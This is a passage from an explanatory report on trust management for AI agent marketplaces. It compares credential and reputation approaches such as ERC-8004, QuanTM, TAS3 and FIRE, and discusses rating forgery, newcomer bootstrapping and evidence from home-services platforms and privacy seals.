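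Identifiers of this kind would make forgery more expensive. Forty false ratings on Base cost about 11 cents in fees when one operator can open forty accounts. If the operator had to recruit forty people at $5 each, the same ratings would cost $200. That is enough to protect a brochure job, but not a contract whose prices would sell for $1,000. The identifiers would also become worth stealing or renting, so the reputation system would also have the weaknesses of credentials.

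Other proposals would require each rating to come with proof that the reviewer paid the agent. At present, between 98.7 and 100 per cent of ratings on the three chains come with no evidence of a payment or a task. Even a real payment doesn't show that the agent did any work, because an operator can pay its own agent through a second account and get the money back, apart from fees. If a payment service charged 5 per cent, forty invented jobs at $10 each would cost the operator $20.

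*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* flagged 92.6 per cent of the 770 ratings on Base that claimed a payment, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. It attributes this to the registry's failure to verify the claims. Yet it also matched 669 of the 770 ratings to actual payments, nearly all of which went through one escrow service, so at least 612 of the flagged ratings seem to have had a real payment behind them. The payment records don't show whether the reviewers paid agents that their own group controlled or the method flagged genuine customers who happened to share a source of funds.

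Independent checks of an agent's work would assess quality more directly, but ERC-8004's registry for them, the Validation Registry, has been slow to launch. In April 2026, QuickNode's documentation (2026) still listed it as pending on the main network of another blockchain, Mantle. In July, 0G Labs (2026) announced that the standard's official deployment had reached its own chain, but named only the Identity and Reputation Registries. As of early October, nobody appears to have announced a launch on the three chains in the study. Ethereum's *ERC-8126*, a related proposal, would let outside providers examine registered agents, give them a risk score from 0 to 100 and post the results to the Validation Registry.

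The number of identities has kept growing. Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, put it at more than 550,000 across blockchain-based AI markets by October. Their design allows for some false ratings and limits what honest agents can lose. Each agent sets a limit on how much it will trust another with, and a payment goes through only along a chain of such limits with enough room left. If two honest agents each extend $10 of trust to members of a dishonest group, the group can put at most $20 at risk, whether it has four identities or ten thousand. After a payment, a good rating restores the amount used, and a bad one removes it permanently.

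A dishonest buyer can still leave false complaints, which use up trust between honest agents. But it must first pay honest sellers, and the design limits the damage to a fixed multiple of those payments. The system also needs some agents that everyone accepts as honest at the start, because the first limits come from them.

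## How can one access decision use both credentials and reputation?

A relying agent can use both by adding a minimum reputation score to its policy, by using reputation to weight credentials, or by having separate services assess each kind of evidence and combining their results. A system that does any of these is a hybrid system. The manufacturer has good reason to want one, because a dishonest operator may manage to buy a certificate or forty good ratings, but buying both is harder. Credentials and reputation also cover different risks. For example, a deletion audit doesn't measure translation quality.

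### A minimum score inside a policy

Bonatti, Duma, Olmedilla and Shahmehri proposed in 2005 that a policy should be able to treat a reputation score as one more condition. In their example, an online shop asks a buyer's agent for a credit card number. The agent's policy contains this rule, written in a language called Protune:

```
allow(visaCard) ←
    credential(member(Requester), bbb),
    trust(self, Requester, buying, X),
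    X > 0.8
```

Here the arrow means "if", and all three conditions must hold. The shop must have a credential showing that it is a member of the Better Business Bureau, which certifies that companies follow their own published policies. The agent then looks up X, how much it trusts the shop as a seller, and releases the number only if X is above 0.8.

A logic language is badly suited to adding up ratings, so a Protune policy uses a special condition to call an outside package and import its result as a fact, which the rule can use like any other. The package might apply the beta formula to the buyer's own purchases or collect ratings from a whole community. The buyer can replace one package with another without rewriting the rule, and a single policy can call several and combine their results. Bonatti, Duma and colleagues wanted this flexibility because it was not yet clear which model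 of reputation would be accepted.

The word "buying" in the rule matters because an agent's score can vary with the kind of job. If nearly all the translation agent's jobs were brochures, as in the earlier example, it scores 0.97 over all jobs but only 0.75 for confidential contracts. With a minimum of 0.8, the manufacturer would accept the agent on the first figure and refuse it on the second. The rule doesn't account for how much evidence X is based on, so an agent with five good jobs can pass as easily as one with hundreds. The manufacturer could have the package also report its confidence in X, and add a condition on that confidence to the rule.

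If access requires both a certificate and a minimum reputation score, neither can make up for the lack of the other. Suppose 10 per cent of dishonest agents and 90 per cent of honest ones can get the certificate, while 20 per cent of dishonest agents and 80 per cent of honest ones can reach the score. If the two are independent within each group, requiring both lets in 2 per cent of dishonest agents and 72 per cent of honest ones. Accepting either lets in 28 per cent and 98 per cent. But independence is doubtful, because an operator willing to pay for ratings may also be willing to pay for a certificate. In the worst case, every dishonest agent with a certificate also has the score, so requiring the score as well keeps out no more dishonest agents.

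The relying agent can also choose between credentials and reputation based on how much is at stake. Bonatti, Duma and colleagues describe a seller who checks only a buyer's reputation for a song that costs a few cents, but asks for a verified credit card when the buyer wants a plane ticket or has a poor reputation.

Some recent designs for AI agents have the same form. Kroehl (2026), in *Trust Without Trusting*, describes a signed authorisation used by his company, MolTrust. In his example, a shopping agent may place orders of up to 250,000 USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, at most twenty times an hour and only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. It may deal only with trading partners whose trust score is at least 60. The credential includes this minimum, so the issuer decides how reputable those partners must be.

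*Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) proposes a similar rule for websites, although its score measures the site's confidence that a visitor is an AI agent, not the visitor's reputation. A visitor must satisfy the site's ordinary access controls and also reach a minimum score, which varies by operation. If the score is missing or too low, the site can give the visitor a challenge and recalculate the score. The manufacturer could similarly give a doubtful translation agent a test job before refusing it.

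### Reputation as a weight on the credentials

West and colleagues designed QuanTM, in which KeyNote evaluates the credentials as usual and a second calculation then estimates how far to trust the result. In their example, the bicycle maker Arrow Bikes receives two requests from the online shop E-Bike, which needs a trusted store's approval to query the order database. Bikes-R-Us, a store that Arrow Bikes owns, approves one request directly. The other is approved only by Driven-2-Bike, a shop to which Bikes-R-Us has delegated its rights.

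Arrow Bikes has set KeyNote to return "True", "Maybe" or "False", and both requests get "Maybe". QuanTM then builds a graph of the parties and credentials that result depended on, and attaches a reputation to each. A party can have one reputation for its own conduct and another for how well it chooses the parties it delegates to. A credential can also have a reputation, based on what happened when people used it before.

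E-Bike's own reputation is 0.67. Arrow Bikes has had three good experiences with it and one bad one, which the beta formula turns into 4/6, and reports from other shops hardly change the figure. QuanTM multiplies reputations along a chain of delegation. Where two parties must both take part, the example uses the lower of their values:

Approval by Bikes-R-Us: 0.92 × 0.86 × min(0.67, 0.72) = 0.53

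Approval by Driven-2-Bike: 0.92 × 0.86 × min(0.67, 0.72 × 0.51 × 0.70) = 0.20

The factors 0.92 and 0.86 come from the part of the graph that the requests share, and 0.72 is the reputation of Bikes-R-Us. The additional delegation to Driven-2-Bike adds the factors 0.51 and 0.70, which reduce the product for the rest of the graph from 0.72 to 0.26.

Arrow Bikes permits every request that gets "True" and refuses every request that gets "False". For "Maybe", it requires a trust value above 0.5, so it accepts the approval from Bikes-R-Us and refuses the one from Driven-2-Bike. Reputation therefore affects only the requests that credentials don't decide, and a shop with a good reputation but no authority still can't read the orders.

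The result depends heavily on how QuanTM combines the numbers. If E-Bike and Bikes-R-Us must both behave well, and each fails independently, QuanTM should multiply their values instead of taking the lower one. The first request then gets 0.92 × 0.86 × 0.67 × 0.72, or 0.38, and Arrow Bikes refuses it too. West and colleagues leave the choice of operation to each application. Multiplying along a chain also limits its length. If every factor is 0.9, six of them give 0.53 and seven give 0.48, so the seventh causes a refusal.

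A fixed minimum also rules out some ways of computing reputation. West and colleagues exclude EigenTrust, a well-known algorithm for file-sharing networks, because its scores are relative to the other agents in the network. A fixed minimum such as 0.5 works only if a score means the same thing in every network.

The manufacturer might find the weights on auditors most useful. If several operators certified by one auditor turned out to keep documents, the auditor's reputation would fall, and all its certificates would count for less. *Beyond DNS* would let clients check an issuer's reputation score for this purpose. West and colleagues also suggest revoking a credential by giving it the lowest possible reputation.

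### Separate services joined at one decision point

*A Flexible Architecture for Privacy-Aware Trust Management* (Böhm, Etalle and colleagues, 2010) describes a more modular design from TAS3, a European project on sharing personal data such as CVs. One service evaluates credentials, another collects feedback, and a third turns business figures, such as delivery times, into scores. A central decision point queries these services and combines their answers according to the policy. It then returns "permit" or "deny", or reports that no policy applies or that an error occurred. Each service has its own language for the kind of evidence it handles, so an operator can add another service without redesigning the rest.

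The simplest TAS3 policies join independent conditions, much like the rule for the credit card. A nested policy uses the answer from one service as an input to another. In the example, a student called Eve will use only services that have above-average feedback from people who, like her, hold a master's degree in business administration. In a slightly simplified notation, her policy is:

⟨reputation, feedback amongst ⟨credentials, master's degree⟩, 0.75⟩

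The decision point evaluates it from the inside out:

1. It asks the credential service for a list of everyone who can prove that they hold the degree.
2. It passes the list to the reputation service.
3. The reputation service averages the feedback that people on the list have given about the provider. Feedback runs from −1 to 1.
4. The decision point permits the request if the result reaches 0.75.

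The credentials in this policy describe the raters, not the provider. That could help with the translation agent's record, because many of its customers cannot read the translations they paid for. Suppose 20 of its 340 ratings come from customers with a credential showing that they are lawyers who read both languages. If 14 of these ratings are good and 6 are bad, the estimate is 15/22, or 0.68, compared with 0.97 for all customers. The manufacturer has far fewer ratings to use, but they come from people who could tell whether a contract was translated correctly. An operator's forty invented customers would also have no effect on the estimate unless each obtained the credential.

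Even the credential service in TAS3 can take into account how similar two credentials are. For example, an employer asks for a master's in business administration, and a student, Alice, has one in business management from the University of Nottingham. A strict check would reject her. But the employer can choose to accept any degree whose similarity to the required one is at least 0.8, and these two have a similarity of 0.9 according to a signed statement. The employer then has to trust both the university and whoever signed that statement.

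Nested policies use more information about the raters, which may endanger their privacy. Böhm and colleagues propose that raters stay anonymous but attach attributes such as a degree to their feedback. But if only one graduate has rated a provider, the average rating among graduates reveals her rating. So they want to publish feedback only in groups of records that look alike and contain several different values of any sensitive attribute. They acknowledge that this is hard when new feedback keeps arriving.

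The relying agent must also trust the services to report accurate results. It could write further policies for assessing them, but Böhm and colleagues think people would more likely pick a fixed set of services run by parties they already trust.

### Proposals, prototypes and one live system

Bonatti, Duma and colleagues supported their proposal with scenarios and ran no experiment. West and colleagues left implementing and evaluating QuanTM to future work, and the University of Pennsylvania's *QuanTM Framework* page still describes the project as in development. The researchers did build a simulator to test reputation algorithms, one component of the design.

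TAS3 got further. By 2010 Böhm and colleagues had a basic prototype that connected all three services and were testing it on scenarios from job placement and health care. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, lists three pilot evaluation reports from TAS3. The 2010 paper doesn't compare the combined decisions with decisions based on credentials or feedback alone, so it shows that one can build such a system but not that it chooses better partners.

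MolTrust's system has been live since March 2026, according to Kroehl. This is a company's account of its own product, and a system can run reliably even if its minimum scores are badly chosen.

A fair test would be difficult to run in a real market, because the manufacturer's records can show wrong approvals but not wrong refusals. To find wrong refusals, the manufacturer would have to hire some agents it would normally refuse, perhaps for low-risk work such as brochures, and those agents might still behave differently on a valuable contract.

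In *On the integration of trust with negotiation, argumentation and semantics*, Bonatti, Oliveira and colleagues wrote that the whole field still had to give potential users measurable evidence of its benefits. They saw no immediate problem with the speed of checking access policies. They were more worried about usability, because studies had found that people write very poor policies even in extremely simple languages. Industry was also still using passwords and had not adopted digital credentials.

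### How likely must good conduct be?

All the designs so far compare a score with a minimum that somebody chose in advance. West and colleagues suggest that one could instead read the trust value as a probability and weigh the possible benefit against the possible loss. They left the details for later, but the basic rule is short. Let p be the probability that the counterpart behaves well, B the relying agent's benefit if it does, and L the loss if it doesn't. Dealing with the counterpart is worthwhile on average if

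p × B > (1 − p) × L, which means p > L ÷ (B + L)

Suppose the manufacturer would gain $10 by giving the translation agent a small contract and lose $1,000 if the agent leaked the prices. The contract is then worth giving only if the probability of good conduct exceeds 1,000/1,010, or about 0.99. The agent's estimated probability of 0.97 is too low, even though it exceeds the credit card rule's minimum of 0.8.

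The manufacturer could wait for a better record. The condition is met exactly when the odds of good conduct, p ÷ (1 − p), exceed L ÷ B, which is 100 here. In the beta formula the odds are (r + 1) ÷ (s + 1), so 331 good jobs and 9 bad ones give 332 ÷ 10, or about 33 to 1. To meet the condition, the agent would need another 669 good jobs without a bad one.

Alternatively, the manufacturer can limit what the agent can do. If the manufacturer replaces most of the prices with placeholders and its document server releases only that version, a leak might cost $50 instead of $1,000. The required probability falls to 50/60, or 0.83, and the agent's existing record is enough. The limit may also reduce the benefit, since somebody has to put the prices back afterwards. If that work cuts the benefit to $6, the requirement rises to 50/56, or 0.89, which the agent still meets.

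Credentials that limit authority therefore reduce L if a program enforces the limit, and reputation helps to estimate p. The two are not completely separate, because a limit can also improve the agent's behaviour. In the earlier example, an agent with a 50 per cent chance of detection resisted any gain of up to $105. It would sell the full price list for $1,000, but it would not risk selling the version with placeholders if a competitor would pay only $40 for it.

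Orders that each stay within a limit can still add up to a large loss. Someone who stole the key of Kroehl's shopping agent could order goods worth 60 million USDC in a single day (250,000 USDC per order × 20 orders per hour × 12 hours) without exceeding the agent's limits on order size, frequency or working hours.

A credential that certifies an attribute may instead raise p, without reducing the loss. Suppose that, among agents with similar ratings, the agent holds a deletion certificate in 90 per cent of the jobs that go well and 30 per cent of those that go badly. By Bayes' theorem, seeing the certificate triples the odds of good conduct, from 33 to 1 to almost 100 to 1. That is just short of the odds the manufacturer needs for the unprotected contract. But if the auditor relied on the same ratings when granting the certificate, the calculation would count that evidence twice.

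Reputation can also determine how carefully to check the work. *AgentReputation* (2026), a proposed framework for AI agents, keeps a separate record for each type of work and uses it to set how much access an agent gets and how thoroughly to verify its results. Suppose a serious mistranslation would cost the manufacturer $200, and a $5 review would be certain to find it. The review is worthwhile if the probability of a good translation is below 0.975. At 0.97 the manufacturer should pay for the review, which would save it an average of $1 per translation.

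All these calculations require the probability of the specific failure that causes the loss, and the translation agent's overall 0.97 may not provide it. A limit on the loss still works when the manufacturer does not know how often the agent leaks.

### What combining costs

A hybrid system is not monotonic, so its result can fall when new evidence arrives. This is useful because complaints about the translation agent can now count against it, but a competitor can also submit false ones. An agent with 18 good jobs and 2 bad ones has an estimate of 0.86. Two false complaints lower this to 19/24, or 0.79, so a relying agent whose policy requires at least 0.8 will refuse it, even though its certificates are all in order. If a real complaint gets lost, the relying agent may approve a request that it should have refused. KeyNote's monotonic rules exclude this second error.

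An additional approval can cause a request to be refused. QuanTM's example averages the stores' reputations when either of two stores may approve a request. Suppose E-Bike has approval from Bikes-R-Us, whose reputation is 0.72, and adds approval from a second store whose reputation is 0.40. The average is 0.56, the trust value falls from 0.53 to 0.44, and Arrow Bikes now refuses the request. An applicant that understood this would leave out the second approval. West and colleagues know that averaging can have this effect, and say that monotonic trust values are neither required nor desired.

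Falling results also cause trouble when two agents negotiate over credentials, each showing one only after the other has shown something. For instance, a buyer might release a card number after seeing the shop's membership certificate. Bonatti, Oliveira and colleagues point out that the usual guarantee against unnecessary failures in such negotiations had been proved only for policies in which no rule overrides another. Nobody knew how overriding rules would affect the guarantee or the computing time.

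The minimum scores are also largely arbitrary. Bonatti, Duma and colleagues use 0.8, West and colleagues 0.5 and Kroehl 60 in their examples, but none derives the figure from the losses at stake. If the score is a probability, then by the expected-loss rule a minimum of 0.8 is right when the possible loss is four times the benefit, and 0.5 is right when they are equal. Someone who saves a few dollars at an online shop could lose much more than four times that amount through a stolen card number.

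How a score is calculated can matter as much as the minimum score required. In a TAS3 example, a research manager scores job candidates by their patents, with one patent counting as 0 and five as 1. A candidate with three patents gets 0.5. If nine patents counted as 1 instead, the same candidate would get 0.25.

A decision that also uses reputation is harder to explain to a refused agent than one based on credentials alone. When a proof of compliance fails, the operator can find out which credential is missing. After a refusal based on a score of 0.79, the operator would want to know which ratings counted, how much each weighed, and whether the decision would have been different a day earlier. The manufacturer may be unable to explain this without revealing who complained.

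An auditor who checks the decision a year later needs the score used at the time, along with the ratings and the version of the formula that produced it. Kroehl's system addresses part of this problem by issuing a signed verdict on each proposed action, which others can recompute from the authorisation and the recorded data. But the trust score used in the verdict comes from a registry run by a single organisation, so the quality of the audit still depends on how much of its calculation that organisation discloses.

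## Can credentials give a newcomer a starting reputation, or carry a record elsewhere?

Credentials can do both, within limits. A certificate justifies a higher starting estimate of a new agent's trustworthiness if other agents with that certificate have done well. An agent with past customers can also show their signed ratings to agents that have never heard of it, but it will probably leave out the bad ones.

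A translation agent that started work last week might do 95 per cent of its jobs well, but it has no ratings yet, so the beta formula gives it an estimate of 0.5. If established agents have estimates of 0.86 and every customer picks the highest, nobody hires the newcomer, so it gets no ratings and its estimate stays at 0.5. *Bootstrapping Trust Evaluation Using a Trust Certificate Model* (Almoaber, 2015) points out that this also hurts customers, who miss agents that may be better than the ones they use.

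### A certificate counted as past jobs

Instead of the beta formula's usual one imaginary good job and one bad one, the manufacturer could start agents that hold the translators' association's certificate with nine good jobs and one bad one. Or it could use 90 and 10, which give the same starting estimate but a different response to failures:

| Imaginary jobs at the start | Starting estimate | After one failure | After five failures |
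|---|---|---|---|
| 1 good, 1 bad (no certificate) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 9 good, 1 bad | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 90 good, 10 bad | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The certificate makes entry much easier. If customers require at least 0.8, an uncertified newcomer needs three good jobs before any of them will hire it, but a certified one can start immediately.

But the certificate also slows the response to bad evidence. With starting values of nine and one, a certified agent must fail eight times in a row before its estimate drops to 0.5, where an uncertified stranger begins. A customer with a minimum of 0.8 would refuse the agent after two failures, or after thirteen if the starting values were 90 and 10. If customers don't share ratings, a dishonest agent can exploit this delay with each of them.

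### What data would justify nine and one?

Starting with nine and one implies that certified agents succeed on 90 per cent of jobs on average, and that their success rates differ by a certain amount. The manufacturer could test both assumptions against the later records of agents that the association certified. If their true success rates have average *m* and variance *v*, the beta distribution that matches them has

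imaginary good jobs + imaginary bad jobs = m(1 − m) ÷ v − 1

If certified agents' success rates average 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.09, a newcomer's starting record should total about ten outcomes, or roughly nine successes and one failure. A standard deviation of 0.03 gives a total of 99, and one of 0.2 gives only 1.25. The more alike certified agents are, the less a few failures should change the estimate for any one of them.

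In an extreme case, nine out of ten certified agents never fail and the tenth is a fraud that always fails. The average is still 0.9, but the formula gives a total of zero. Zero is correct because a single failure would expose the fraud, and the certificate should then count for nothing.

Even if every agent's true success rate were 0.9, luck alone would give the observed rates a standard deviation of about 0.07 with 20 jobs per agent, so the manufacturer has to subtract this effect from the observed spread. It should include the records of agents that failed and left the market, and count only jobs like the ones it wants done. It also needs success rates for uncertified newcomers. If those also average 0.9, all newcomers should start at 0.9 and the certificate adds no information.

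Even good data may become outdated once customers act on it. A certificate that brings work immediately is more attractive to operators who plan to exploit it, so later holders may be worse than earlier ones.

### Certificates and insurance in CertainTrust

Hauke, Volk and colleagues, in *Integrating Indicators of Trustworthiness into Reputation-based Trust Models*, added certificates to an existing reputation model called CertainTrust. The model computes

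estimate = c × t + (1 − c) × f

Here *t* is the share of past jobs that went well, and *f* is the initial value for a stranger. The certainty *c* grows from 0 with no experience to 1 after a set number of jobs, ten in the example.

A certificate changes only *f*. The certifier states a quality level, such as 0.95, and *f* rises to that level or to the customer's trust in the certifier, whichever is lower. If the customer trusts an auditor at 0.8, the auditor's certificate can raise a newcomer's *f* from the usual 0.5 to at most 0.8. If the customer trusts the auditor at only 0.4, *f* stays at 0.5.

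The certificate's effect fades much faster than with nine and one. After five failures, *c* is 0.83, so the estimate for an agent that started at 0.95 falls to 0.16. After ten jobs, the certificate no longer affects the estimate. This limits the damage from a bad certificate, but a certificate backed by a lot of data fades as fast as one backed by little.

Customers also rate the certifier by its clients' results, so each good job by a certified agent improves the certifier's record and each failure worsens it. The auditor of the translation agent's operator checked only whether the operator deletes documents. It would be unfair to blame the auditor for mistranslations, which it cannot influence. The auditor would also get credit for jobs in which a leak went unnoticed. Hauke and colleagues avoid the first problem by assuming that a certificate covers the whole service.

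Insurance reduces the customer's loss instead of raising the estimate. Let *p* be the probability that the job goes well, *G* the customer's gain if it does and *L* its loss if it doesn't. If the insurer pays valid claims with probability *i*, the customer's expected benefit is

p × G − (1 − p) × (1 − i) × L − (1 − p) × cost of claiming − premium

Suppose a brochure job brings a gain of $20 if it succeeds and a loss of $50 if it fails. For a newcomer with a 0.5 probability of success, the expected benefit without insurance is −$15. If insurance against the loss costs $3, the insurer pays 95 per cent of valid claims, and making a claim costs $2, the expected benefit rises to $4.75, so hiring the newcomer is worthwhile.

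At that price, an insurer can break even only if about 6 per cent of jobs or fewer fail, and it would lose heavily if half did. A low premium is therefore evidence that somebody with money at stake expects the newcomer to be reliable. In Hauke and colleagues' main example, the insurer is a credit card company that refunds customers.

A newcomer can also show a statement, signed by an established firm, that the two work together. The customer then counts its own experience with that firm toward the newcomer's reputation, but at a reduced weight, which was one half in the simulation. If the manufacturer had nine good dealings and one bad one with the logistics firm, a newcomer associated with the firm would start with a reputation of 0.83.

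Hauke and colleagues tested these ideas in a simulated market with 250 customers and 15 providers. After 300 of the 800 rounds, they added a new provider with a success probability of 0.95. Certificates made no difference in the early rounds, but they helped customers find this newcomer and considerably raised the average gain. Insurance helped mainly in the first 250 rounds, when customers were still trying many bad providers.

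All the certifiers in the simulation were honest, and they set each certificate 0.1 below the provider's true success probability. The results therefore show the value of accurate certificates, but not how accurate real ones are. Hauke and colleagues acknowledge that raising a stranger's starting value from 0.5 to 0.95 also gives malicious providers considerably more to exploit.

### References from past customers

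An agent that has worked elsewhere can ask its old customers for references. Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006), in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*, call this certified reputation and include it in a model named FIRE. It works as follows:

1. After each job, the agent asks the customer for a signed rating between −1 and +1.
2. The agent stores the ratings it likes best.
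3. When a new customer shows interest, the agent sends it these ratings.
4. The new customer checks the signatures and averages the ratings, giving more weight to recent ones.

The new customer doesn't have to search for witnesses or persuade them to answer. Each old customer gives its rating only once, and a contract could require it to provide one. The method can't help an agent that has never had a customer, but a few jobs are enough to start using it.

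FIRE combines references with the relying agent's own experience, reports from witnesses, and rules about roles, such as trusting agents with the same owner. Each source has a coefficient: 2 for own experience and for rules, 1 for witnesses and 0.5 for references, which Huynh and colleagues expect to be too favourable. FIRE multiplies each coefficient by a measure of reliability, which is 1 − (1/2)ⁿ for *n* fresh ratings that agree.

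Suppose the purchasing agent has rated a translator 0.2 on two recent jobs, and the translator presents ten recent references of 0.9. The agent's own experience gets a weight of 2 × 0.75, or 1.5, and the ten references together get about 0.5. The combined value is (1.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) ÷ 2, or about 0.38, so the agent's two ratings outweigh the ten references.

If the translator is a stranger and no other source is available, the references alone determine the trust value, which is 0.9. Their low coefficient doesn't reduce it, because there is nothing else to average it with. FIRE also calculates a low overall reliability, about 0.09 out of 1, but customers in the simulation chose providers by the trust value without considering its reliability.

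The simulation had 100 providers: 10 good, 40 ordinary, 45 bad and 5 unpredictable. A job could be worth anything from −10 to +10 to the customer, and quality fell when the provider was far away, so even honest customers could rate the same provider differently. Huynh and colleagues compared two groups of 500 customers. Both used their own experience and witnesses, and one also used references. The average gains were:

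| Job | Without references | With references |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | −0.50 | 0.71 |
| 3rd | −0.35 | 2.94 |
| 5th | 0.40 | 5.02 |
| 8th | 1.80 | 5.92 |
| 10th | 2.57 | 5.89 |

Over the first ten jobs, customers with references gained about 44 in total, compared with 8 for the others. Customers that relied on their own experience alone needed more than 100 jobs to do reasonably well, and even then gained less than customers with references did after five.

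All ratings in the simulation were honest. It showed that true references quickly help customers find good providers, but it did not test whether the method still works when praise is forged or providers make deals with referees.

### The ratings an agent leaves out

A signature on a reference proves which key signed the rating, but it doesn't prove that the agent has shown all its ratings. Huynh and colleagues expect a rational agent to present only its best ratings, so they advise treating references as evidence of what an agent can achieve, not as a guarantee of its minimum performance.

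Ten good references show that an agent has done at least ten good jobs. An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time needs about 11 jobs to collect them, one that succeeds half the time needs 20, and one that succeeds 10 per cent of the time needs 100. If the purchasing agent enters only the ten references into the beta formula, all three agents get 11/12, or 0.92.

It would help greatly if the purchasing agent knew the total number of jobs. If there had been 20, it could count every missing rating as bad. An agent that showed ten good ratings would then score 0.5, and one that showed 18 would score 0.86. Agents would also have a reason to disclose mediocre ratings, since any they hid would count as complete failures.

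Someone other than the agent has to confirm how many jobs it has taken on. Customers could register each job in a shared log before they know how it will turn out. *AgentReputation* warns that signatures on a log's entries don't stop whoever runs the log from deleting some of them. It proposes storing the details elsewhere and their cryptographic fingerprints on a blockchain, where no single participant can remove them. The log would still omit jobs that nobody registered.

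The agent also receives its references directly from customers, so it knows who criticised it. It may retaliate against that customer or serve them better next time to get a better reference. Huynh and colleagues left these effects to future work.

### A portfolio of signed statements

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal by researchers at Google DeepMind, would extend references to markets of AI agents. An agent's reputation would be a portfolio of signed statements about particular skills. In an example that fits the manufacturer well, a relying agent searches for agents with a credential for translating legal documents, issued by a reputable AI consortium.

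Completed work would also produce credentials. After verifying a result, the customer would sign a receipt stating that the agent completed a given task on a given date to a given specification. The specification would let the manufacturer distinguish work on a contract from work on a brochure, even if the work was done in another market.

These receipts record successes, so they don't show how often the agent failed. *Intelligent AI Delegation* also considers a permanent ledger of both successes and failures, but notes that an agent could inflate its record by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. A specification on each receipt would help a relying agent notice this tactic.

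The new relying agent must also know something about who signed a portable record, because an agent can invent customers and sign valid receipts in their names. The manufacturer could accept receipts only from companies it knows or whose identity an issuer has certified, but then a small agent with honest, obscure customers would have few receipts the manufacturer would accept. A bad record is even harder to carry across markets, because the agent can choose not to present it and enter as a newcomer.

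Under the proposal, an agent's authority would grow as its reputation improved. Agents given little trust would face mandatory oversight and limits on transaction value, while those with a strong reputation would work with minimal intervention. If an agent's reputation dropped suddenly, the system would immediately withdraw its permissions, including any it had passed on to other agents.

A relying agent can hire a newcomer without risking much by starting with small limits on the newcomer's authority. But the newcomer can behave well until its limits are high enough to make cheating worthwhile, so its authority should not grow faster than what it stands to lose.

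The proposal is a conceptual framework and reports no experiment. It gives no numbers for how fast authority should grow or how large a drop in reputation should end that authority.

### Separate records for separate kinds of work

*AgentReputation* also separates skills, but it calculates each skill's score from the outcomes of individual jobs. A "reputation card" for each kind of work records every outcome, how it was verified, how strong that method is, and any later dispute or penalty. For software, it ranks static analysis, which examines code without running it, below automated tests, and ranks both below review by experts who try to break the program.

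*AgentReputation* gives the example of choosing an agent to audit the security of a program that handles $10 million. Agent α has done 500 debugging jobs with a 92 per cent success rate, and ten security jobs that only automated scanners checked. Agent β has done 50 debugging jobs and 30 security audits, and expert reviewers judged 85 per cent of the audits successful. A single score would favour α because of its debugging record. The paper's system excludes the debugging records and selects β.

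Separate cards alone don't settle the choice between α and β. If all ten of α's security jobs passed the scanners, the beta formula gives α 11/12, or 0.92, on that card, while β gets only 0.83. With this formula, β scores higher only if a scanner's pass is discounted to less than about 0.38 of an expert's. *AgentReputation* ranks methods by strength but doesn't yet measure how much stronger one is than another, which it lists as an open problem. The example is an illustration, and nobody has tested whether the framework picks better agents.

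Separate records also make the newcomer's problem more common, because an established agent becomes a newcomer whenever it tries a new kind of work, as the translation agent does when it moves from brochures to contracts. *AgentReputation* suggests that newcomers could deposit more money, work first in an isolated environment, or complete demonstration tasks, but leaves the right balance to future research. As a demonstration task, the manufacturer could ask a new agent to translate an old contract that has already been translated well. This would test the agent's skill at little risk, but it would not show whether the agent would keep secrets that a competitor would pay for.

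## What happens in markets where buyers can see both?

The simulations in the previous section assumed that every certifier and rater was honest. Economists have also studied real markets, where honesty isn't guaranteed. On a home-repair platform, reviews and prices strongly affected whom customers hired, while licences made little measurable difference. Among popular websites, those with a well-known privacy seal were more likely to be untrustworthy than those without it.

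Three findings about a certificate or rating are easy to confuse: that buyers act on it, that it predicts quality, and that requiring it raises quality. Suppose translators with a law degree make half as many mistakes in contracts as other translators. Customers may still never ask about degrees. If a new law required every translator to get one, mistakes might not halve, because the people who chose to study law may already have been more careful.

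### Do buyers act on licences and reviews?

*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) uses records from a large American platform for home services such as painting and plumbing. A customer describes a job, and a limited number of professionals reply with a price. Next to each quote, the customer sees the professional's average star rating, number of reviews and, if the platform has verified a licence, a badge.

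Farronato and colleagues compared the hiring rates of the same licensed professionals before and after the platform displayed their badges, because professionals with and without a badge may differ in other ways. After a professional uploaded proof of a licence, the platform typically took about six days to check it and display the badge, so customers who received quotes during that time could not see it. The platform's employees said the length of the delay did not depend on the professional.

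The hiring rate did not change significantly when the badge appeared. The data do not rule out an effect of about one percentage point, which would matter somewhat, since only 7 per cent of quotes led to a recorded hire. A professional's first review raised the hiring rate by 2.8 percentage points. The first review raised it by 10 points in a smaller sample, which had better information about when customers decided and a higher baseline hiring rate.

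Farronato and colleagues also ran regressions on nearly 1.9 million quotes. In the regression with the most controls, the badge had an effect of 1.5 percentage points, which was only marginally significant. An extra 0.06 of a star, or a few dollars off a $200 quote, would have about the same effect.

Their survey of 5,219 people who had recently paid for home improvements is consistent with this. When asked for up to three reasons for their choice, half mentioned price, 13 per cent mentioned reviews and fewer than 1 per cent mentioned a licence. About 61 per cent knew the person they hired was licensed, but roughly half of them learned this only when they signed the contract.

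Customers may have ignored the badge because they assumed that the law already kept unqualified people out, or because they thought good reviews made a licence unnecessary. In the version published in 2024, Farronato and colleagues report some evidence that customers treat licences and reviews as substitutes. The experiment measures only the badge's effect, because a professional without a badge may still hold a licence and mention it in a message.

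Buyers responded strongly to reviews, but this doesn't show that the reviews were accurate. Half of all quotes came from professionals averaging 4.9 stars or more, so the ratings did little to distinguish them.

### Does a certificate pick out the better sellers?

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested two seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors about privacy, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine. He needed to know how the sites really behaved, and took this from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software gave each sign-up form a separate email address and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered on virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Edelman compared the results with the two certifiers' membership lists for about half a million popular sites:

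| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

By Bayes' theorem, a seal is good news about a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones:

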